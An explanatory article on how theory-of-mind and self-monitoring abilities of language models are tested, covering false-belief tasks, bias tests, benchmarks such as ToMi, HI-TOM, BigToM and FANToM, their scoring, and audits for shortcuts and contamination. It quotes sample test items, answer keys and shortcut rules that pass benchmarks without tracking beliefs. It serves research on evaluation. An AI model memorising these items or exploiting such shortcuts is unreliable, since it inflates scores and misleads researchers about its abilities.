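# Theory-of-mind and self-monitoring tests for language models: what they measure and their known confounds

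## What are these tests meant to measure?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to agents and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. For example, someone who sees a colleague hurry back to an empty meeting room might infer that she believes she left her keys there. Psychologists have studied this ability in children and apes since the late 1970s. In the 2020s, researchers began giving tests from that work to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues.

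Self-monitoring means detecting facts about one's own processing, such as a likely error, an unwanted influence or an altered internal state. A model monitors itself when it correctly flags one of its answers as a probable guess, or when it detects that an applicant's gender has shifted its verdict on a loan.

Researchers can't observe either ability directly. They infer it from a model's answers, which can be right for reasons unrelated to the ability. This is why much of the debate in this field is about test design rather than scores.

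### The false-belief task

David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" in a 1978 study of chimpanzees. An animal would watch a person struggle with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and would often expect the sensible next step, such as fetching a box to stand on. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), was among the commentators who saw a gap in the evidence. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, illustrate it with a piece of chocolate. Suppose A knows that the chocolate is in the basket and watches B search for food. A may expect B to look in the basket because A attributes a belief to B, or just because the chocolate is there. When B's belief matches reality, a correct prediction does not show which of the two A relied on. If B is wrong about where the chocolate is, the experimenter can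 tell, because an observer who relies on B's belief will predict a different place from one who relies on the chocolate's actual location.

In a false-belief task, something in a story changes without an agent's knowledge, and the test-taker has to say what the agent believes or will do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner designed the first one for children in 1983. In their story, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it to another cupboard, and the child has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting was not the main cause of the errors, since the four- to six-year-olds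 had lost track of where the object started in only about a fifth of theirs.

Two years later, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) published the best-known version in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* They used a simpler story to compare autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. In the story, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, even though the marble is now in the box.

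This story alone cannot show that a child understands belief. Hedger and Fabricius (2011), in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, describe a child who has no notion of belief and reasons only that the returning character cannot see the object, so does not know where it is, so will get it wrong. With two containers, the only wrong place is the one that used to hold the object, so the child passes. Adding a third, irrelevant option can reveal this reasoning. When Fabricius and a colleague did so with more than 150 five- and six-year-olds, many who had passed the standard tasks chose the irrelevant option.

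The other way is a true-belief control, a matched story in which the agent does learn of the change, so the correct answer differs. Sally watches Anne move the marble to the box before leaving, so the correct answer is that she will look in the box. A child who assumes that someone who can't see an object will be wrong about where it is will still say the basket and fail. A child who reports where the marble is passes the control but fails the false-belief story. Of these three strategies, only following Sally's belief passes both. In one experiment that Hedger and Fabricius review, which used real and fake rocks instead of a hidden object, 58% of five-and-a-half-year-olds passed both versions, 25% passed only the false-belief version and 13% passed only the true-belief one.

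Researchers dispute whether those failures mean that five-year-olds lack a concept of belief. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, point instead to pragmatic factors, meaning how children interpret an adult's question. For testing language models, the method matters more than the dispute, because using both stories catches wrong strategies that either story alone would miss.

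### Two objections to the task

Bloom and German raise a more general worry, which has two parts. The first is that the task requires more than theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters through a story, work out that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. Three-year-olds often pass when experimenters simplify the question or make the move less eye-catching, and they fail comparable tasks that involve no beliefs, such as saying what an out-of-date photograph shows. A failure may therefore come from limits in memory, language or attention.

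Theory of mind also involves more than passing the false-belief task. Bloom and German cite an experiment in which two-year-olds needed a parent's help to reach a toy on a high shelf. The children named the toy and gestured towards it more often when the parent had been absent while it was put there. They seem to have been sensitive to what the parent knew, though they were far too young to pass the Sally-Anne false-belief task. The encyclopedia OECS reports that apes and monkeys similarly understand others' desires and their knowledge or ignorance, though it remains doubtful that they understand false beliefs. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) sorts theory-of-mind tests into seven categories: intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts, beliefs (which include the false-belief task) and non-literal communication.

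Bloom and German still saw a use for the task. They thought we can learn little from failure, but that success by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee "would be big news". Success by a language model is less informative, because its training data very probably included the literature on Sally and Anne, which a two-year-old has not read.

### Belief tracking as a rule

These stories test belief tracking, the part of theory of mind that involves keeping a record of what each agent believes and updating it only with what that agent has seen, heard or could infer. Let S(t) be the state of the world after event t, and B(t) the agent's belief about it. If the agent learns of the event, their belief takes the new state of the world, so B(t) = S(t). Otherwise their belief stays as it was, so B(t) = B(t − 1).

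Applied to Sally-Anne, the rule gives this record:

| Event | Marble is in | Sally believes | Anne believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket; Anne watches | basket | basket | basket |
| Sally leaves | basket | basket | basket |
| Anne moves the marble to the box | box | basket | box |
| Sally returns | box | basket | box |

The answer to the test question is in the third column of the last row. In the true-belief control, Sally sees the move, so her entry changes to "box" along with Anne's. Hedger and Fabricius describe a subtler control, in which Maxi's mother takes the chocolate out while he is away, then changes her mind and puts it back. The rule also covers this case, because Maxi saw neither move, so his belief has not changed, and it happens to be true.

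State tracking means keeping the second column correct by recording where things are and who is present as events unfold, whether or not anyone's beliefs are involved. A model that loses track of the marble, or of Sally's absence from the room, will give wrong answers about beliefs because of this tracking error. To apply the words "learns of", someone also has to decide whether Sally could see through the window or heard about the move from a friend. Predicting where she will look also requires assuming that she wants her marble.

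A record like the one in the table does not obviously require a concept of belief. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) describe a simpler system that can track, within limits, what others perceive, know and believe without representing those attitudes as such. They argue that it would account for systematic success on many false-belief tasks. So even a pass achieved without tricks doesn't show how much the test-taker understands.

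### Self-monitoring and the three kinds of bias test

Psychologists also test whether children recognize their own past false beliefs. The experimenter shows a child a Smarties tube, asks what is in it, reveals that it holds a pencil, and then asks what the child had thought was inside. Younger children typically fail to acknowledge their mistake. The lecture notes *Knowledge of Mind*, drawing on a meta-analysis of 178 false-belief papers, report that it makes hardly any difference whether the question is about the child's own belief or someone else's.

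The equivalent test is awkward for a language model because the model's earlier answer is usually in the conversation, where the model and anyone else can read it. Researchers therefore also look for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer could not get from the same input.

Many self-monitoring tests concern bias, and "bias test" can mean three different things. The example for all three will be anchoring, in which a person's estimate tends to drift towards a number they have just seen.

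A **susceptibility** test measures whether an irrelevant feature changes the model's answer. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark covering eleven categories of bias, includes a question about how common a disease is. The model first has to say whether the figure is more or less than 80% (the anchor), and then gives a higher estimate than it does after a low anchor. Every item has one version with the irrelevant feature and one without, so the experimenters can attribute any difference in the answers to that feature. The method works only if the feature is in fact irrelevant. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, points out that relying on the anchor may be rational when the quantity is invented and the anchor is the only information available.

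A **recognition** test measures whether the model can name a bias. For example, the experimenter describes a person whose estimate was influenced by an arbitrary number and asks what went wrong. A model can pass using textbook knowledge, so passing doesn't show whether arbitrary numbers also influence its own estimates.

A **self-detection** test measures whether a model notices what is influencing its own answers. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, stated the applicant's race and gender, and asked what the model would have decided without knowing them. Experimenters can check a model's estimate, unlike a person's, by running the same model on the same case with race and gender removed. Both models' answers were further from these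 blind answers with the instruction than without it.

Of the three, only self-detection bears directly on self-monitoring. A model might be barely affected by anchoring yet have no insight into why, or it might explain the effect fluently and still be affected by it.

### Cues, shortcuts and contamination

A cue is a word, position or phrase in the test item that correlates with the correct answer. A shortcut is a rule for getting the right answer from cues without using the ability under test. The children who reason "can't see it, so gets it wrong" are using a shortcut. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example that suits language models better. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks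 are usually kept there.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount the criticism that one well-known set of results for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, came from previously published tests that the model had probably seen in training. Contamination makes it possible for a model to recognise a story and recall its answer, but does not prove that the model did so. Using a newly written story does not remove the other cues, as the fork example shows.

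The training text describes the classic bias experiments and the results that psychologists expect, as Bose notes, so a model may reproduce a human bias because it has read about it. This contamination can create an apparent weakness on bias tests, whereas on false-belief tasks it creates an apparent strength.

### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Researchers can accept the same scores and still disagree about whether a model has theory of mind. Hu and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to people confusing whether a model gives the same answer as a person, given the same story, with whether it reaches that answer by the same computation. They compare this to multiplication. A program that looks up every product in a stored table gives the right answers, which is enough for someone who only wants products but doesn't show that the program has learned to multiply. They also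 imagine an engineer who builds a robot to pass the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching its own forehead rather than the reflection. The engineer programs the robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot, so we learn nothing about self-recognition when it passes.

On this account, the positive and negative claims in the literature seem to conflict but can both be true. Positive claims mostly rest on models behaving as humans do. In a study by Michal Kosinski, for instance, GPT-4 solved 75% of the false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Researchers who make negative claims mostly point to mistakes that models make when the stories are slightly altered, which they take as a sign that the models were never doing the computation humans do.

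Hu and colleagues think that evaluation should aim at the computation. That seems right for the scientific question, but it is hard to do, because researchers have to infer the computation from the pattern of successes and failures. Bloom and German's first objection also applies here, since an altered story may be harder in ways unrelated to belief. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they cite an experiment in which people also did worse on the altered versions, though not as badly as the models.

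### The model and the system around it

A test score may also describe a whole system rather than the language model alone. Researchers often test a model together with a memory, a search tool or a separate program that keeps track of beliefs. Hu and colleagues mention two projects of the last kind. One added symbolic reasoning components that operate while the model is producing its answer. The other trained the model to translate the story into logical expressions and left the reasoning about beliefs to a separate program. Scores went up in both cases, and PDDL-MIND, a more recent system, also scores higher than its language model does alone. Such results are useful to anyone who wants a working product, but they are poor evidence about the model. The update rule above takes only a few lines of code, and once a program applies it, the model may be left with mostly translation.

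The same caution applies to self-monitoring. Christian and Mazor later gave their models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. If the model first removes race and gender from the question, they cannot affect the copy's decision. The system can then report what the model would have decided without that information, even though the model itself is no better at predicting that decision. The model still has to call the tool, and GPT-4.1 did so in 35% of cases when asked for the decision it would have made without information about race and gender.

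The source of a bias is even harder to locate in agents, systems in which a model takes a series of steps towards a goal. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents that can search for information. It uses the order of items to test for anchoring, and a prewritten history of dead ends to test for the sunk-cost effect, the reluctance to abandon something one has already put effort into. A skewed final answer may come from the model or from the order in which material reached it, and a single score for the whole agent does not separate the two.

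## How are theory-of-mind benchmarks built and scored?

A single Sally-Anne story is a poor test of a language model, since one right answer could be luck and the story was probably in the model's training data. Researchers therefore build benchmarks, which are large sets of test items with fixed correct answers and a scoring rule. They need thousands of stories that differ from the classics and from one another, each with an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute, and it is hard to get both variety and clear answers.

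### Stories from a template

The easiest way to write test items is with a program that fills slots in a template. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) used this method to create ToMi, a set of short stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test. An item in this style would be: "Ella and Jack enter the kitchen. The ball is in the basket. Jack leaves. Ella moves the ball to the box. Where will Jack look for the ball?"

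ToMi uses a program that records what every character believes as it generates a story, and takes the correct answers from that record. The program discards surplus stories until it has equal numbers with a true belief, a false belief, and a false belief about another character's belief (a second-order belief). ToMi also asks where the object really is and where it was at the start. These questions help distinguish a model that has lost track of the object from one that has trouble with a character's belief.

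Automatically generated answers can still be wrong. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) notes that some of ToMi's second-order questions have the wrong answer, and that its stories can leave a container's location unclear. Readers then rely on common sense about the objects and may disagree with the official answer. *Think Twice* (2023) uses a corrected version of ToMi, which adds sentences such as "The basket is in the front yard."

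*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the template method to longer chains of belief. Each story has five questions, one for each order from zero to four. The zeroth-order question is where the object really is, the first-order question is where one character thinks it is, and the fourth-order question is where A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks it is.

In one story, five people are in a workshop with a pear in a red treasure chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves, followed by Charlotte and then Benjamin. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella puts it back in the red chest and leaves last. Aiden then tells everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer.

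Charlotte last saw the pear in the suitcase, but the correct answer to "Where does Charlotte think the pear is?" is the blue drawer, where Aiden said it was. The instructions tell the model to assume that people believe a speaker who left the room after they did, and Aiden left after Charlotte. Isabella left after Aiden, so she doesn't believe him and still thinks the pear is in the red chest. Without this rule the answer would be unclear, because a real person in Charlotte's place might not trust Aiden. But with the rule, the item also tests whether the model follows it.

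*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) puts the score from guessing at about 6.7%, because each question has 15 answer options. A model can also gain undeserved points by repeating its first-order answer when the second-order question has the same correct answer. GPT-4 gave the same answer to both questions 72.4% of the time, although the correct answers matched in only 30.9% of cases. He et al. therefore also report joint accuracy, which credits an answer only if the model has answered all the lower-order questions about the same story correctly. GPT-4 got about 59% of individual questions right in 2023, but its joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at order four.

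### Stories written by a model

Template stories are repetitive and don't read like ordinary prose. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) used a template for the structure of each story but had GPT-4 write the sentences, one for each part. In the causal template for their benchmark, BigToM, a character wants something, perceives something and forms a belief, and then an event changes the situation.

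In one item, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The researchers then add a sentence saying either that Noor sees the swap or that she doesn't, and ask which milk she believes is in the pitcher. Changing that sentence turns a false-belief task into its true-belief control, so if a model passes one and fails the other, the researchers know that the sentence made the difference.

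Other versions ask what Noor will do next, or describe what she does and ask what she must believe. In a further control, an irrelevant event occurs (a musician starts playing) and the milk stays the same. The 200 filled templates, each with 25 conditions, give 5,000 items.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of the templates GPT-4 wrote and judged that about 92% and 96% of them followed the intended structure. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) dropped 50 of their initial 1,250 BigToM items from *Jev-ToM*, a comparison of twelve models on nine benchmarks, because the stories left out the event that the answer depended on. GPT-4 scored highest of the models tested on BigToM, but it is hard to say whether writing the items helped.

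### Collections of psychologists' tests

ToMi and BigToM mostly test reasoning about beliefs. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is broader, with eight kinds of test from psychology that cover 31 abilities. Besides false-belief tasks, it includes hints that a listener has to decode and stories in which someone may have said something tactless. To limit contamination, the researchers wrote all 2,860 items themselves instead of copying published tests. They wrote the items in Chinese, taking ideas from social media posts, and then translated them into English with GPT-4's help.

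Every item is multiple-choice, so scoring is easy, but the scores depend heavily on the options. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The question is why Mike might feel guilty rather than proud. One option is that he made a serious mistake in the competition and worries that others will discover it. Another is that his brother works very hard, with no free time, to pay for Mike's lessons. Either could cause guilt, so the item works only if readers agree on which explanation is better. After discussing their disagreements, the researchers agreed on 99.4% of the answers.

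*CogToM* (2026) is a larger collection of the same kind. Each question has four options, including wrong ones that closely resemble the right one. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that CogToM has more than 8,000 items from 46 kinds of test, checked by 49 people.

### Conversations that people join and leave

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) argue in *FANToM* that written stories reveal too much of the answer. For example, a narrator may mention that Carlos did not see someone move the apple. A conversation has no narrator, so the model has to work out what each person knows from who was present when each thing was said.

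FANToM has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions. An OpenAI model older than GPT-4 wrote the conversations, which are small talk on topics such as pets or personal growth. People leave the conversation with an excuse, miss part of it, and come back. GPT-4 identified what the returning person had missed and wrote questions about it. Crowdworkers checked the results, and the researchers removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that the workers marked as wrong.

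In the paper's main example, Kailey goes to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. The questions are:

| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | What breed is Linda's dog? | Golden retriever |
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She does not know |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the fact question? | Linda, David, Sally |
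| Answerability, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer to it? | Yes |
| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access, yes/no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

The fact question tests whether the model understood the conversation, which the other questions depend on, and doesn't require theory of mind. The answerability questions require the model to find the answer and then decide who heard it. The information-access questions supply the answer, so the model only has to decide who heard it. The belief question has a two-option version and a free-text version. Kim and colleagues made the wrong answer share more words with the conversation than the right answer does, so a model that relies on word overlap will tend to choose wrongly.

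All the questions except the first depend on who was there when Linda described her dog, so someone who has understood that should get them all right. Kim and colleagues call it "illusory" theory of mind when a model answers some of these questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning.

### The "All" score

FANToM's strictest scores are designed to detect this inconsistency. A model earns credit on "All" only if it correctly answers the two-option belief question, both list questions and both kinds of yes/no question about the same piece of information. A list counts as correct only if it names everyone who knows and nobody else. A stricter variant, "All*", also requires a correct free-text answer to the belief question.

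A model can do well on single questions and still have a low "All" score. Suppose each set has five questions and the model gets each type right with probability p. If its errors are independent, it gets a whole set right with probability p⁵. If the errors all fall in the same sets, the "All" score is p. If they are spread over as many sets as possible, the score is 1 − 5(1 − p), or zero if that is negative.

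| Accuracy on each question | "All", errors spread out as much as possible | "All", independent errors | "All", errors in the same sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 85% | 25% | 44% | 85% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |

This understates the problem, because the model has to answer the yes/no questions for every person in the conversation. With four people, a set has eleven answers rather than five. If errors are independent, a model with 90% accuracy would get all eleven right 31% of the time (0.9¹¹), and one with 80% accuracy would do so 9% of the time.

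The version of GPT-4 that Kim and colleagues tested in June 2023 scored 73.3 on the two-option belief question and 85.9 and 90.3 on the two kinds of yes/no question, but only 37.8 and 36.4 on the lists. Its "All" score was 12.3. The list scores are lower partly because a list is wrong if the model misjudges even one person. But if a list were equivalent to four independent yes/no questions, GPT-4's yes/no scores would imply list scores of roughly 54 and 66. It did much worse, so either the list format caused extra difficulty or the model was not using one stable record of who knew what. The "All" score can't separate these explanations.

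### FANToM in 2026

In 2026 a blogger reran FANToM with newer models on 174 question sets, a fifth of the total, chosen to keep the original mix of question types and conversation lengths. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded the answers in place of the original scoring programs. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, and humans scored 87.5.

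The improvement is large, but probably smaller than a comparison with GPT-4's score of 12.3 suggests. GPT-4 got that score when it answered directly, and it scored 26.6 when Kim and colleagues told it to think step by step. The higher score is the fairer comparison if the 2026 models reasoned before answering, as recent models usually do. When the researchers retested the same version of GPT-4 in October 2023, it scored much lower, with 4.1 for direct answers and 14.8 with step-by-step reasoning. The change of grader may also account for some of the difference.

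The 2026 models still did better on the belief question, which is multiple choice, than on the lists. Some of their mistakes were failures to track beliefs. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew about it. Other mistakes came from too much caution. GPT-5.5 left a man named Cash off a list because he had not explicitly shown that he knew something, although he had been there when the others discussed it.

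The figures for newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 series, are not comparable. Chung and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Luna 1,805 two-option questions from FANToM and scored each question separately. It got 72.2% right, but this does not show that it did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 67.4. In the same comparison, a GPT-3.5 model from 2023 got 77.6%, while an earlier version of GPT-3.5 had scored 0.1 on "All" in the original FANToM paper. The models had to reply with only the label of an option, which may have lowered the scores of those that benefit from reasoning.

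Some recent scores are still low. *CogRSI* (November 2026) reports FANToM "All*" scores between 4.3 and 18.2 for several prompting methods, though the best of these methods had 71.2% accuracy on the belief questions. A FANToM score therefore means little without the model, the prompt and the exact scoring rule.

### Small human samples

The human figure of 87.5 is an "All" score, which counts only sets answered without a mistake. Kim and colleagues report the single-question scores separately, as 93.8 for belief, 90.6 for answerability and 90.6 for information access. Eleven student volunteers answered 32 sets between them, with one student per set. The single-question scores correspond to 30, 29 and 29 sets out of 32, and the "All" score to 28. The students therefore made eight errors, all in four sets. Independent errors would have given an "All" score of about 77, so the errors seem to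 come from students failing to understand a few of the conversations.

That is encouraging for the idea behind the score, but 32 sets is a tiny sample. By a standard calculation, 28 out of 32 is compatible with a true rate from about 72% to 95%. GPT-5.5 is probably below the students, but by how much is very uncertain. The students also had an easier task, because they answered only the two-option belief question and the two list questions. Models must also answer the yes/no questions correctly to get credit for a set, but Kim and colleagues left these out for the students because they considered them redundant for people.

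For ToMBench, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 graduate students, who worked through the Chinese version together and averaged 85.4%, compared with 75.3% for the best GPT-4 model. The researchers used the same human figure for English, citing evidence that language and culture make little difference. The students disagreed with the answer key on about one item in seven, although the people who wrote the items agreed almost perfectly. Some of those disagreements must come from carelessness, but others may come from items like the one about Mike's guilt. On such items, a model that scores higher than the students may only be better at guessing what the item writers had in mind.

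### Disputed answers and unreliable graders

One FANToM item shows how an answer key can be wrong. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is listening, and then Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The key's answer is no, because Nina was absent when he described it. The model in the rerun answered yes, because Collin seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

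The model's answer is at least as good as the official one. It attributes to Collin a false belief about who is in front of him, which is the sort of inference the benchmark should reward. The oddity may come from how Kim and colleagues generated the conversations. Their prompt for bringing in a character described that person as coming back after leaving. If the model writing the dialogue mixed up who had left, the conversation would no longer match the record used for the answer key.

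The answer key can also be doubtful when the conversation is coherent. In one of the paper's samples, Gina misses Anna's explanation of how she motivated herself during hard workouts. After Gina returns, Anna mentions that she likes energetic music when she exercises. The official answer is that Gina believes Anna motivated herself with music, but Gina could just as reasonably have no opinion. Checking a model's reasoning alongside its answer would help identify such cases.

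Even when the answer key is right, the grader may score a reply incorrectly. FANToM's original scoring program searched replies to the yes/no questions for phrases such as "knows" or "does not know". This kind of rule can misgrade a reply such as "He knows nothing about it". For free-text answers, the program used numerical representations of the sentences to measure whether the reply was closer in meaning to the right answer or the wrong one. Kim and colleagues found that nonsense, such as a character's name repeated many times, could count as closer to the right answer, so they added a measure of word overlap.

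The summary figures can also be wrong. *CogRSI* reports that FANToM's official scorer printed a higher total for one method, PercepToM, than the question-by-question results supported. The two agreed exactly for every other system in that comparison.

Chung and colleagues count any invalid output as an error, so a lower score may partly reflect trouble with the output format. In one of their experiments, where models had to choose an answer together with a supporting reason, 8.3% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's responses were invalid or failed, compared with under 0.1% of GPT-5.6-Luna's.

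A language model can grade unexpectedly worded answers better than a list of accepted phrases can. Ma, Gao and Xu (2023), in *ToMChallenges*, proposed an early automatic grader for open-ended answers that ran on GPT-4. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, warn that its accuracy may depend on GPT-4's own theory of mind. The risk is smaller when the grader is given the correct answer and only needs to compare two texts, but it will then mark down a good answer if the answer key is wrong.

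In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) object to scoring only the final answer. In their example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box and still be wrong about where Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is. They therefore ask models to list every character's beliefs in each of 895 stories from ToMBench. The best model scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and spurious beliefs.

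This method reveals more than a multiple-choice answer, but it relies more on AI at every stage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the reference lists for the 895 stories, and GPT-5 judged whether two statements of a belief matched. Bawatneh and colleagues chose their annotation model by comparing candidates' annotations with human ones for 21 other stories. Developing the benchmark still took more than 1,000 hours of human work.

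## How can cues alone answer a false-belief question?

A language model can answer many false-belief questions correctly by following a simple rule about words or positions, without tracking who believes what. The share of questions such a rule gets right depends on which stories the test contains and in what proportions.

### Five stories and three rules

In each story below, Sally first puts her marble in a basket. The question is where she will look for it at the end.

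| Story | Correct answer | "Answer the first location" | "If someone leaves, answer the first location, otherwise the last" | "Answer where it is now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sally leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box | basket | right | right | wrong |
| B. Sally stays and sees Anne move it to the box | box | wrong | right | right |
| C. Sally leaves, Anne moves it to the box, and a friend tells Sally | box | wrong | wrong | right |
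| D. Sally leaves, and Anne moves it to the box and back again | basket | right | right | right |
| E. Sally leaves but watches through a window as Anne moves it to the box | box | wrong | wrong | right |
| Score | | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

"Answer where it is now" has the best score, although it ignores Sally. It fails only on story A, but that is the only one of the five in which Sally's belief is false. In the other four, the marble is where she thinks it is, so giving its location is enough.

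The choice of stories matters just as much for the rule about leaving. Stories A and B are a false-belief task and its true-belief control. Using both is enough to detect the other two rules, because each gets only one story right, but the rule about leaving gets both right. That rule fails only when Sally leaves and still finds out, as in stories C and E.

A rule's score also depends on how many stories of each kind the test contains. With equal numbers of each story, "answer where it is now" scored 80%, "answer the first location" 40% and the rule about leaving 60%. In a test of 100 stories, with 60 like A and ten like each of the others, the same rules would score 40%, 70% and 80%. A score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the mix of stories.

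A stricter test could give credit only for getting both A and C right, which none of the three rules does. But another rule would still pass, because it gets all five stories right: "If the story says that Sally saw or heard about the move, answer the last location, otherwise the first." To rule it out, the test needs a story in which Sally watches the marble go from the basket to the box and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a drawer. Sally will look in the box, which is neither the first location nor the last. Each added story rules out some shortcuts, and the remaining rules increasingly resemble belief tracking.

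*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) found that the mix of stories in a test makes a difference. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its questioners. The paper compared a set containing only variants of the standard Sally-Anne story with ToMi, which also has stories where a detail is missing or repeated. Models scored significantly lower on ToMi, even after the researchers put both sets in the same format. Shortcuts are a likely reason, though ToMi also includes second-order questions, which are harder.

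### An audit of eight datasets

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Zhong, Lai and colleagues looked for such rules in widely used datasets. They became suspicious after training a model on HI-TOM, the benchmark with up to four levels of nested belief. The model got over 95% of third- and fourth-order questions right, but only 89.5% of first- and second-order ones, which should have been easier.

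They then audited eight datasets in two ways. First, they showed a language model a sample of questions with their answers and asked it to suggest shortcuts. They turned each suggestion into a small program and ran it on questions that the language model had not seen. A rule h counted as a plausible shortcut if

A(h) − max(1/K, m) ≥ 0.2,

where A(h) is the rule's accuracy, K is the number of answer options and m is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The result also had to be statistically significant.

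In a large test with equal numbers of the five stories above, always answering "box" would score 60%. "Answer where it is now" would score 80%, which is just enough to count as a shortcut. The rule about leaving would not count, because it would score 60%, the same as always answering "box". In a test made only of stories A and B, that rule would score 100% against a baseline of 50%, so the audit would detect it.

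The other check was for surface features that correlate with the right answer, such as an option's length or the number of words it shares with the story. Zhong and colleagues measured how much each feature reveals about whether an option is correct, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and flagged a dataset if the average was 0.15 or more.

Four of the eight datasets failed the audit: HI-TOM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM, a large set of generated stories. On these, the shortcuts outscored GPT-4o (a 2024 OpenAI model, used without extra training) by over ten points.

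| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HI-TOM | Answer where the object was when the outermost person in the question left | 95% overall, 99% on third- and fourth-order questions |
| ExploreToM | For "In which room?", answer the only room mentioned or the most prominent one | 98%, on 58% of the dataset |
| ExploreToM | For containers, answer the last one mentioned | 72%, on the other 42% |
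| ToMi | If the question has "really" or "now", answer the final container | 100% where it applies |
| ToMi | If the question has "beginning", answer the first container | 98% where it applies |
| FANToM | For "Does this person know?", answer yes if the name appears in the short version of the conversation | 85% where it applies |
| FANToM | In two-option fact questions, reject the option containing "does not provide" | 100% where it applies |

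These cases are not equally serious. The ToMi rules answer only the control questions about where the object really is and where it was at the start. Answering a "really" question with the object's final location is correct. Zhong and colleagues report that the two rules reach 75% on ToMi overall. This is a good reason not to average belief questions with control questions, but it doesn't show that ToMi's belief questions are easy to answer from cues alone.

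FANToM's fact questions are also comprehension checks. A model that used only the two FANToM rules would get an "All" score of zero, because neither rule answers the belief or list questions.

The HI-TOM result is more damaging. For a first-order question, the rule is close to proper belief tracking, since people generally believe an object is where it was when they left. But a fourth-order question asks about four people's beliefs, and the rule uses only one person's. If it gets 99% of these questions right, they hardly test nested belief.

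### Why belief questions are more exposed

All four datasets that failed rely on questions a model can answer by tracking events. The four that passed also include questions about mental states such as intentions or attitudes. Zhong and colleagues conclude that belief questions are especially prone to shortcuts when a model or program has generated the stories. The answer to "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is one of a few places named in the text, and the order of events determines which. If a generator repeats the same order of events, a place's position in the text, such as first or last, predicts the answer. Sally's reason for hiding the marble may not appear in the text at all, in which case a model can't find it by position.

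This pattern doesn't mean that belief questions must have shortcuts, because *OpenToM* and *ToMATO* also have belief questions and both passed the audit. *OpenToM* (2024) describes how its creators searched their stories for phrases that overlapped with the questions or gave the answer away, and revised 17.8% of the drafts by hand. Such editing may explain part of the difference. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts, so a dataset that passes the audit may still contain some.

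### What training on each kind of data does

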